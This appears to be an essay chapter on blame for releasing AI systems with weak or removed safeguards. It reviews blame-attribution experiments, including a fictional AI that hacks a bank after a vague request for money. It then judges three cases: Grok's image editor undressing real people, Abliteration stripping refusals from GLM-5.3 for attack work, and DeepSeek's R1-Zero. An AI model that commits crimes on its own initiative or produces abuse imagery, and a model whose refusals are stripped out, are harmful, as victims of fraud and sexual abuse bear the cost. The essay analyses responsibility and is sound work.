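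Bea published a stripped model for the fees and didn't care that fraudsters would use it. Many people would say that she intentionally helped to rob pensioners. Yet few would say that she intentionally advanced the work of researchers who learned something from her model, though she was equally indifferent to them. She deserves serious blame for her indifference, but it is easy to mistake it for a wish to cause harm. Anton did have that wish, because he wanted the victims to lose their money.

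### Omissions and distant harms

Barry and colleagues describe omission bias as a preference for harms that result from omissions over equal or smaller harms that result from acts. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that the difference between acts and omissions influences moral judgment mainly by changing what people regard as the cause, and that the difference between harming someone as a means and as a side effect works mainly through judgments about intention. On this view, many patterns in moral judgment come from how people think about causes and intentions whether or not morality is at stake.

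When a model is released, people may mistakenly see the visible removal of a safeguard as more of a cause of harm than the failure to add one. An observer may blame Ines, who undid her model's refusal training, more than Omar, who never trained his to refuse, even though they published identical models.

Comparing two such cases directly can change how people judge them. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, asked people about policies that either knowingly harmed a resource to prevent greater harm or let the greater harm happen. When people considered the options separately, their approval of doing harm depended partly on their style of thinking and how far they endorsed moral rules. When they considered both together, the total harm affected their approval but the difference between doing and allowing harm did not. This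 doesn't prove that the difference is unimportant, because seeing two totals next to each other may draw attention to the numbers and away from who did what.

People also tend to blame someone less when other people's actions come between that person and the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) summarises earlier research on such causal chains. People usually see later events as more important causes than earlier ones, though this tendency almost disappears if the earlier person broke a norm and the later one did not. They also generally assume that a harm is less likely the further it is from the action, so they judge more leniently. Distance matters much less if they think the links in the chain are strong.

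The leniency therefore depends partly on assuming that serious misuse is unlikely, which may be false for a model release. If thousands of people download the model, serious misuse can be likely even if each of them is very unlikely to commit it. So the number of people who had the model matters when deciding whether to excuse a modifier because a stranger committed the crime.

### Blame when an AI robs a bank

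Carro and Lagnado then ran five experiments of their own, each with 50 to about 160 British and American participants. In most versions of the story, an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a request from a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the scores didn't have to add up to 100.

In some versions Brown tells the AI to break into the bank. In others he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses the crime. The fourth study added the AI's developer to each version. The fifth left the developer out but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The average blame ratings were:

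| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| Same, with a developer who ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown only asks for money | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| Same, with a developer who tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Brown only asks for money, AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not in the story |

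One developer ignored its test results and released an AI that it knew could suggest attacks on banks, in order to get ahead of competitors. The other failed to run enough security tests. Participants blamed the two about equally, and the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. Given the spread of the answers, a larger sample would also be unlikely to blame the developer who knew over about four points more than the other.

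Participants noticed the difference in knowledge, rating the developer's ability to foresee the harm at 81 when it had the test results and 62 when it had tested too little, but they didn't blame it more when it had the results. In judging a real release, it would be a mistake to overlook the difference between recklessness and negligence because the outcome was terrible and the company obviously failed. Equal blame is sometimes right, as it may be when a developer, like Dora, avoids a test for fear of the result. But a developer may also test too little through inexperience or lack of money, and participants didn't know why this one had.

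Another weakness of the comparison is that the two stories also differ in what Brown did. One developer appears beside a criminal, while the other is the only person in the story who clearly did wrong. If appearing beside a criminal makes a developer look better, this could have offset some extra blame for knowing about the danger.

When Brown had only asked for money, adding the developer lowered his blame from 50 to 36, even though in the new version he also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which ought to count against him. When he had ordered the hacking, adding the developer made no real difference to his blame. A company's failings therefore seem to reduce the blame on a user whose own fault is debatable, but have little effect on the blame for a deliberate criminal.

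Some of that reduction may be reasonable. A person who learns that the developer skipped important tests may conclude that Brown was entitled to trust the product. The fall from 50 to 28 when the AI becomes two components is much harder to justify, since no one in the story behaves any differently. People seem to be dividing a fixed amount of blame, although nobody asked them to. A modifier might benefit in the same way from a detailed account of the developer, the redistributor, the hosting site and the app's builder, even if nothing in it excuses the modifier.

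These comparisons are between participants in separate studies, and those in the later studies were about eight years older on average. The age difference could explain part of the change.

How much participants blamed the AI also depended on its role. In the third study, the AI gave the orders and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to break into the bank, participants gave him 87 points of blame and the AI 57. When it only told him to make money and he chose the crime, they gave him 94 and the AI 26. Brown got about 87 whether he ordered the break-in or was ordered to commit it. People apparently look for a human to blame when a human meant to do wrong, but blame the AI heavily when the only human in the story did not.

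### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

An AI can't pay compensation, so anyone who blames it must eventually decide which people should answer for what it did. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this decision in a November study of 199 Americans with university degrees, who acted as mock jurors. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Each juror read two of four stories about unintentional harm and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story.

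The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. For a story about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had originally given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%, although the facts were the same.

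In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". The term suggests that the company should have absorbed the whole share, a view they discuss without fully endorsing. A juror may reasonably think that the AI's share belonged to nobody and scale up the other shares. But in 26 of these cases (27%), the victim or user received more fault than such scaling would explain. Those cases make up about 7% of all the divisions in the analysis, so most jurors didn't make this mistake.

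People may make a similar mistake when a model stripped of its safeguards produces something shocking. They may say that the model defrauded the teacher and later, when someone has to be held responsible, decide that she should have been more careful. It is safer to trace the model's part in the fraud to particular people from the start, including whoever trained it, whoever removed its refusals and whoever typed the request.

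One of the stories resembles a public release. A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer begging for help, one with a generative AI tool and the others with traditional voice-cloning software, and shares them on a forum. An unknown scammer uses one of the recordings to trick the influencer's husband out of $100,000. The police never find the scammer, and jurors had no option to assign the scammer fault. On average, they gave roughly a fifth of the fault to the couple and most of the rest to the fan, who knew nothing of the scam. Outside a courtroom too, people may direct their anger at a modifier whose username they know instead of at an anonymous fraudster who deserves it. The study can't show how often this happens, because it didn't include a version in which jurors could blame the scammer.

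In the final stage, some jurors learned about legal rules with a threshold, such as one that gives victims nothing if they bear at least half the fault. These jurors changed their findings enough to cross the threshold in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only about rules without thresholds. Those who crossed it and explained why talked about the facts and never mentioned the money. One raised a company's fault from 10% to exactly the 51% that would make it liable for all the damages the victim could recover, and justified this by assuming that the company had given the user a reassurance that wasn't in the story. Such cases illustrate how someone who has already decided that a releaser should pay might find new facts to support the decision, but there are too few of them to say how common this is.

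### An influence that did not appear

Many critics worry that describing AI in human-like language, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", misleads people about who is responsible. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages, in human-like or plain wording, about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms.

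The wording had little or no effect on these rankings or on other views about AI. The 97 participants who instead read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI did change their views, so the experiment could detect a change. Nguyen and colleagues also found at most a weak link between how much jurors tended to see AI systems as having minds and how much fault they assigned to the AI. Hou and colleagues caution that years of exposure might have an effect that one sitting does not. Still, a person judging a release has more reason to worry about which people the story leaves out than about whether it says the model "decided" something.

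### From unstable judgments to correct ones

If Brown gets 50 points of blame in one version of the story and 28 in another, though he did and knew the same things in both, at least one of the figures is wrong. The experiment can't show whether people blame him too much when the AI is a single system or too little when it is two components, because there is no independent measure to compare their answers with.

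Evidence that something influences people's judgments also doesn't show that the influence is a mistake. John's knowledge affected both whether readers said he did harm and whether they thought he owed compensation. Most people would defend the effect on compensation. The effect on whether readers said he did harm is an error only if doing harm doesn't depend on what a person knows, a philosophical claim that a survey can't establish. Knobe accepts this limit in his own work, writing that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" and that side effects may be unintentional even if people call them intentional. Likewise, a majority choosing "enabling" shows that people find the category natural, but it doesn't show that enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it.

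Public opinion matters more where a duty depends on what people can reasonably expect. If users generally assume that a hosted chatbot has a filter, that assumption gives the company a reason to warn them before removing the filter. Surveys are a good way to find out whether users assume this.

These effects may also differ in size for real releases. Participants spent a few minutes on stories about strangers, and none of the AI stories involved a person who modifies models or a model with its safeguards removed. The experiments are more useful for identifying possible mistakes than for calculating how much to correct a judgment.

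### Five checks on a first reaction

Someone judging a release can apply these findings by retelling the facts in a different way and seeing whether their verdict changes. If it does and they can't find a good reason for the change, they should distrust their first reaction.

1. Leave out the motive. Describe which safeguards were missing, what the releaser did and who could get the model, then decide whether this was doing, enabling or allowing harm. Bring the motive back when deciding how much blame is due.
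2. Leave out the outcome. Imagine judging the release on the day of publication, before anyone had misused the model. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on a person's state of mind, while judgments of blame also depend on whether the person caused harm. The harm may affect what the releaser owes the victims, but it can't make the decision to publish more reckless than it was at the time.
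3. Replace the harm with a benefit. Suppose the releaser had foreseen that the model would help cancer researchers and had been just as indifferent to them. If it would be odd to say that the releaser helped them intentionally, indifference alone doesn't show that the harm was intentional either.
4. Put two releases side by side. Compare a model that lost its safeguards with an equally dangerous one that never had any, then consider each alone again, in case the comparison has hidden a difference that matters.
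5. Change the cast. Judge the releaser with only the user in the story, then add the developer, the redistributor and the hosting site. The releaser's blame should change only if what these others did affects what the releaser knew, could reasonably expect or could have done.

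## Three releases judged step by step

Real releases are harder to judge than invented ones because many of the facts are missing or in dispute. In the three cases below, xAI put an image editor online with weak safeguards, the startup Abliteration removed the safeguards from another company's model and advertised the result, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model it had never trained to refuse.

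### What happened with Grok's image editor

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, xAI gave X users a tool for editing photos by typing a short request. A user could reply to a stranger's post, tag Grok and ask it to undress the person in the picture. Many people did this, and some of the pictures were of children.

*Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports the best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million generated by Grok. It estimated that Grok created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

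The figure for children is less certain than the figure of 3 million. It is 0.5% of all the images, so it must be based on about 100 pictures in the sample, and sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Judging someone's age from a picture is also uncertain. The figure of 3 million is based on about 13,000 pictures, so sampling error hardly affects it, but "sexualised" is a broad word, and not every such image is illegal or shows a real person.

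Other counts suggest a similar volume. The North Carolina Department of Justice cites a New York Times report that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women. That is at least 8,300 sexualised images an hour, compared with about 11,400 in the campaign group's count. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites an analysis of a single day that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour. Differences of this size are unsurprising because the three counts use different definitions and cover different periods.

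Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. The company first limited the image tools on X to paying users, and on 14 January X announced it had stopped the Grok account on X from putting real people into revealing clothing. The North Carolina department said the measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualised images.

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence) and SpaceX, which owns both. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users to a lagging product, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". It also quotes instructions in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone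 is underage. Oregon alleges that xAI skipped adequate testing before release and did not properly filter requests or images.

*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice in itself. No court has decided either case.

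The company replied that sexual images of children, and explicit images of real people made without their consent, have no place on X or in Grok. It said the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. It says it now checks every request before Grok makes an image, and every image afterwards.

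### xAI's contribution and its users' choices

Virginia accuses the companies both of removing safeguards and of declining to add them. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) leaves open which happened, writing that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". xAI acted in either case, because it built the editor, offered it to X's users and kept it running. The distinction would matter if xAI had only stood by.

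xAI also did more than supply a tool, because its own system made each picture and X displayed it. A modifier who publishes weights has no part in what happens on a stranger's computer. xAI's position is closer to that of Quinn's passenger, who lets the train run on. Barry and Øverland might still call xAI's role enabling, since a user had to ask for each picture. On Woollard's account, X's public policy of "zero tolerance" towards child sexual exploitation strengthens the case against the company, because it gave people a reason to expect protection. On most of these theories, xAI needed a strong justification for offering the editor in that form.

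xAI has argued in court that the user is responsible. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reports that xAI accuses Harwood of uploading innocent photographs of adults and children and trying to turn them into explicit images, in "a calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool". The company says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the American centre that collects tips about child abuse, leading to at least 244 arrests.

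According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI also wants Harwood to cover what it may have to pay his victims, because its terms of service make users responsible for such costs. Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) reports that xAI faces claims elsewhere, including one in London, that test whether the developer is responsible for what its users make.

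If the accusations are true, Harwood is heavily to blame. Harwood's blame wouldn't reduce xAI's if Zimmerman and Blomberg are right that blame isn't a fixed amount. The terms of service may determine who pays the victims, but a contract between xAI and Harwood can't settle what either owes to people who never signed it.

Some users did trade tricks for getting past Grok's limits, but the claim that users worked hard to get round the safeguards is doubtful as a general explanation. Vergnolle writes that a picture and a few words were enough, and it is hard to believe that people were defeating a serious safeguard about 190 times a minute. One victim's lawsuit, which Techdirt quotes, alleges that her stepfather made more than 7,000 abusive images of her with Grok and chose it because it was "less restrictive than other AI models". If so, the weak safeguards influenced his choice of Grok as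 well as what it produced for him.

### How much the editor added

The right comparison for Grok's image editor is the same editor with a working block on sexualised pictures of real people. Some users would then have used Photoshop or open image generators instead, but nobody has measured how many. Even if nine in ten of the pictures would have existed anyway, Grok added about 300,000 in eleven days, including about 2,300 that appeared to show children.

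That is probably too generous to xAI. Grok required no skill, and it worked inside a network where the victim's friends and colleagues could see the result. Someone who would never have installed an image generator could humiliate a stranger on impulse. The apparent fall in sexualised images after the January changes also suggests that many users gave up once the editor became more restrictive.

Reports of suspected child exploitation are weaker evidence. Oregon points out that xAI and X together submitted 116,850 in December and 220,234 in January. Some of that increase could come from closer monitoring during the scandal, and both figures cover more than images that Grok made.

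### What xAI knew and why it released the editor

The launch should be judged on what xAI could have known in December, before the flood of images that followed. Campaigners had given a fairly specific warning. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) recalls that in August a coalition of fifteen groups asked the authorities to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. The groups quoted an xAI employee as saying that it could "do nudity". The generator was then a separate app that made it harder to use photographs of real people, so xAI should have been more careful about building the editor into X.

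Other warnings are less useful as evidence. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), the former engineer Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly told xAI it was neglecting safety. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* reports that Kim left in September 2025 and that no court has tested his claims. He reportedly warned about discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, so his allegations don't show that anyone warned managers about the image editor. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, more than thirty organisations also criticised Grok's safeguards months beforehand, but they wrote to the White House.

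The staffing is more telling, if the reports are right. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter, the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. xAI can't say it couldn't afford more staff, as a small university laboratory might.

The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports Virginia's claim that Musk led a decision to set Grok apart from its rivals through sexual content, because he and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits". This is a more serious accusation than carelessness. xAI did market Grok as less restricted, with a "spicy" mode and a promise to answer questions that most other systems reject.

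But "spicy", like "uncensored", also appeals to adults who want erotic fiction. Popular AI reproduces a 14 January post in which Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". If that was the policy from the start, xAI wanted Grok to produce sexual content, but not of real people. But xAI may have adopted the policy only after the scandal broke, in which case the post is little evidence of what it intended in December.

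Musk's early reaction is evidence of his attitude. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that he first laughed at the altered images and praised X's growth in users. Techdirt describes him answering "perfect" when Grok put him in a bikini. If we conclude that he wanted women and children to suffer, we may be reading an intention into indifference, as in Knobe's experiment. The evidence fits Bea, who wanted the fees, better than it fits Anton, who wanted the victims to lose.

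By early January the pictures were in public view on the network of xAI's sister company, so whatever xAI knew at launch, it then knew that people were using the editor to hurt others. It could have switched the editor off that day, which no publisher of open weights can do with a released model. Instead it limited the editor to paying users, which was a poor substitute. People who pay are easier to trace, but the pictures kept coming, and Virginia says that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

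A tool for making erotic pictures of imaginary adults can be justified under the four questions, because it gives honest users something they want and puts few outsiders at risk. Letting people digitally undress real strangers fails the second question. Users who want erotic art lose almost nothing if the editor refuses to do that, and Musk drew the same line in his post. Virginia alleges that most major developers had already built their products to refuse such requests.

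### What the EU requires and what xAI owes

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI tools for "nudification", the making of fake nude or sexual pictures of real people. The ban amends the EU's AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The Act's prohibitions apply to the companies that provide AI systems as well as the people who use them, so a provider may not put a banned system on the EU market. In practice, a company with a general image editor now has to stop it from producing such pictures, not just forbid them in its terms of service, or it risks offering an illegal product.

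The ban came almost a year after the launch, so it can't make the launch more blameworthy. But it matters for later releases, because a company in Europe can no longer say that conventions about who should prevent this kind of harm are unsettled.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks of its services, yet X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission is investigating, and its delay may have allowed some harm, but X had the information before the Commission did.

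xAI and X owe the victims more than an ordinary bystander would, as the poisoner does in Hanna's case. According to Oregon, nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's study were still public a week or more after the group had identified them. Oregon also alleges that of more than 135,000 reports xAI made to the abuse centre, fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. A company that blames its users has a particular duty to help the police find them. It also has money for compensation. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about these images.

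Based on public information, launching the editor was at least negligent and probably reckless, and leaving it able to undress real people in January was worse. The most important missing fact is what xAI's own tests and messages showed before the launch. If xAI had good reason to trust its filter and users defeated it in an unexpected way, the launch was a much smaller fault. If managers expected people to undress strangers and counted on this to bring in users, the victims' pictures were part of the plan. This would be what Quinn calls direct agency, and it would put xAI close to the worst of the five people who published the same model.

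### Abliteration's model that "doesn't say no"

Around the start of September 2026, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Z.AI had released the original open-weight model the month before. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that Abliteration advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and recommends the new model for attacking computer systems and for testing defences and AI agents, work that other models refuse. A spokesperson said the company's models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The models can't produce images or video.

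Abliteration sells the removal of refusals, so nobody has to infer from disputed documents that it removed them. By McMahan's test, removing them counts as doing harm if users commit crimes with the model, because Z.AI provided the refusals and they were already working. The comparison with supplying a weapon supports much the same conclusion. Abliteration is therefore harder to excuse than a firm that merely declines to filter other people's models.

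The company's customers make their own decisions, and many of them are probably honest. In Gizmodo's view, the company is aiming at developers annoyed by the strict safeguards on models such as Anthropic's Fable 5, which refused harmless questions about biology and computer security. But a company that offers the public help with attacks must expect some customers to carry out real ones.

The defence that someone else would have done the same is strong here, because others would soon have removed the refusals from a model as popular as GLM-5.3. Hugging Face's experience with an earlier GLM model suggests that the refusals may not have mattered much for some security work either. Abliteration probably made the most difference for requests that GLM-5.3 reliably refuses, and for customers who couldn't have found or run a stripped copy themselves. As with Franz, the ready availability of a substitute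 doesn't clear the company of its part in any crime committed with the model's help, but it does mean that the release needed less justification.

The refusals that Abliteration kept are the best evidence of its state of mind. They show that it considered how people might use the model and found some uses unacceptable. This counts in its favour, since it evidently wanted to avoid some kinds of harm. But it also means the company can't use Emil's excuse that the danger never occurred to him. A company that can keep refusals about self-harm could have tried to keep those about poisons and fraud, but its spokesperson named neither among the exceptions. There is no sign that it wants anyone to commit a crime, and its advertisement addresses security testers, not fraudsters, so recklessness is a likelier charge than intent to help criminals.

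Whether the charge succeeds depends on Abliteration's reasons for releasing the model, which are better than xAI's. Security testers need models that will carry out attacks. Vetted access does not yet meet that need for everyone, since the lower level of OpenAI's programme still gives little help with advanced work. A self-taught researcher whom Anthropic would turn away may have good reason to pay for Abliteration's model.

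But that reason covers security work, and the company could have removed only the refusals that obstruct it and tried to preserve the rest. It could also have sold the model only to customers it had checked. Gizmodo calls it reckless to respond to excessive refusals by removing all safeguards. This is slightly unfair, since the company kept two of them, but the criticism is right about the others.

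Z.AI shares some responsibility, because it could foresee that somebody would remove the model's safeguards. Its staged release of GLM-5.3 was more careful than most, but whether that was enough depends on whether it tested the model with the refusals removed. The American government also shares responsibility. Gizmodo notes that the voluntary federal safety checks introduced last summer exempt open models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies can sell "access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". The lack of a law is a fair reason to criticise the government, but it doesn't excuse Abliteration's choice.

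On this evidence, Abliteration acted recklessly, though with a partial justification, and it deserves less blame than xAI does for keeping its editor running in January. The verdict depends most on who can use the model and whether anyone monitors that use. If Abliteration checks its customers and cuts off those who attack strangers, it is running something like a vetted programme with looser rules, and much of the criticism no longer applies. It deserves considerably more blame if it sells to anyone and keeps no records, or if it lets people download the weights.

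### Open models with little safety work

The best-known early example of an open model released without safety training is Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released as its first model in September 2023. Mistral stated on the model's Hugging Face page that the version trained to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism, and that it hoped to work with others on adding guardrails. In a paper the next month, Mistral offered a short set of instructions that developers could place before each conversation. The model refused all 175 unsafe requests in the company's test when given these instructions, but anyone running the model could leave them out.

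Mistral 7B was a weak model by 2026 standards. Meta had already published raw models of the same size in the summer of 2023, and people were already removing the safeguards from others, so the release gave criminals little they didn't already have. Mistral also warned people who might otherwise have relied on safeguards the model lacked. It's hard to blame the company for much beyond publishing first and thinking about safeguards afterwards, a habit that becomes more serious as models improve.

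A more recent case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose weights the company published in January 2025 alongside those of R1. Both models work through problems step by step. According to DeepSeek's paper, the company trained R1-Zero by rewarding it only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in a particular format. R1, the model meant for general use, went through a further stage that also rewarded harmless answers. DeepSeek found that this safety training made R1 refuse some ordinary questions, which lowered its score on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese.

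R1-Zero is therefore a model whose safeguards were never added, like Omar's. But DeepSeek had a method of adding them that worked at least partly, and was using it on the other model. It can't claim, as Omar might have, that it lacked the means to do refusal training. DeepSeek also acted by publishing R1-Zero's weights, so it did more than fail to protect people.

As in the other cases, DeepSeek can't defend the release of R1-Zero by pointing to its users' choices, since anyone could download it. More importantly, few criminals had a reason to prefer the model, which mixed languages, wrote answers that were hard to read, and was too big for a home computer. R1 was easier to use, and Sokhansanj's tests suggest that DeepSeek's refusals were not especially strict anyway. Releasing R1-Zero probably added very little harm compared with releasing only R1.

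DeepSeek also had a good reason to leave out refusal training. It wanted to show that a model could learn to reason from rewards alone, and a second kind of training would have made the result harder to interpret. Other researchers could check the claim only if they had the model. DeepSeek could have given the weights only to researchers who asked, but an open release added so little danger that its convenience was probably enough to justify it.

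The weak point in DeepSeek's release is its effort to find out about the danger. The January paper reports many tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but none of whether either model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation when the journal *Nature* published a revised version in September, eight months after the weights were released. DeepSeek had the skill to run many other tests, so it could have run some for these dangers before the release.

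Later results suggest that the danger was small. In OpenAI's worst-case study, even a newer version of R1 was generally weaker in biology than gpt-oss, which OpenAI thought safe enough to publish. But DeepSeek didn't have those results in January, so they can't justify its decision. If it published R1 without checking how dangerous it was, it was negligent, even if by luck the danger was small.

R1-Zero's release was therefore probably permissible, and DeepSeek deserves mild blame for the missing tests. If DeepSeek did in fact test R1-Zero privately and found nothing worrying, it deserves no blame. If those tests found a serious danger and DeepSeek published the model anyway, the release was reckless, whatever its value to research. The people who host the model or build products on it have their own duty to add safeguards, and DeepSeek made this easier by explaining how it had trained the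 model.

### The three verdicts compared

Comparing the cases can distort them, because we know in detail the horrifying harm Grok's editor caused and almost nothing about what people have done with the other two. Even so, the differences between the cases don't depend mainly on outcomes. xAI could see the harm as it happened and could have stopped it, and it had no good reason to leave real people unprotected. DeepSeek lacked that control but had a real purpose that required a model without refusals.

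| | Grok's image editor | Abliteration's model | DeepSeek's R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Weak; unclear whether xAI removed them or never built them | Mostly removed from another company's model | Refusal training never added |
| Kind of contribution | Doing harm, or very close to it | Doing harm, by supplying a dangerous tool | Supplying a tool with a safeguard missing |
| User's choice | Users are to blame, and so is xAI | Little defence if anyone can buy access | Little defence for a public release |
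| Difference made | Large | Probably small for routine security work, larger for requests GLM-5.3 refuses | Probably very small |
| Intention and foresight | Disputed at launch; knowledge by early January | Foresaw misuse; no sign of wanting it | No sign of wanting harm; no published tests for danger |
| Justification | None for altering pictures of real people | Good for security work, poor for the rest | Good, given the low danger |
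| Who else shares responsibility | The users, and X for displaying the images | Criminal users, Z.AI, the US government | Criminal users, hosts and later developers |
| Verdict | Serious blame, heaviest for January | Reckless, with a partial justification | Probably permissible; mild blame for not testing |
| Fact that could change it | What xAI's tests and messages showed before launch | Whether the company checks and monitors its customers | Whether DeepSeek tested the model privately, and what it found |
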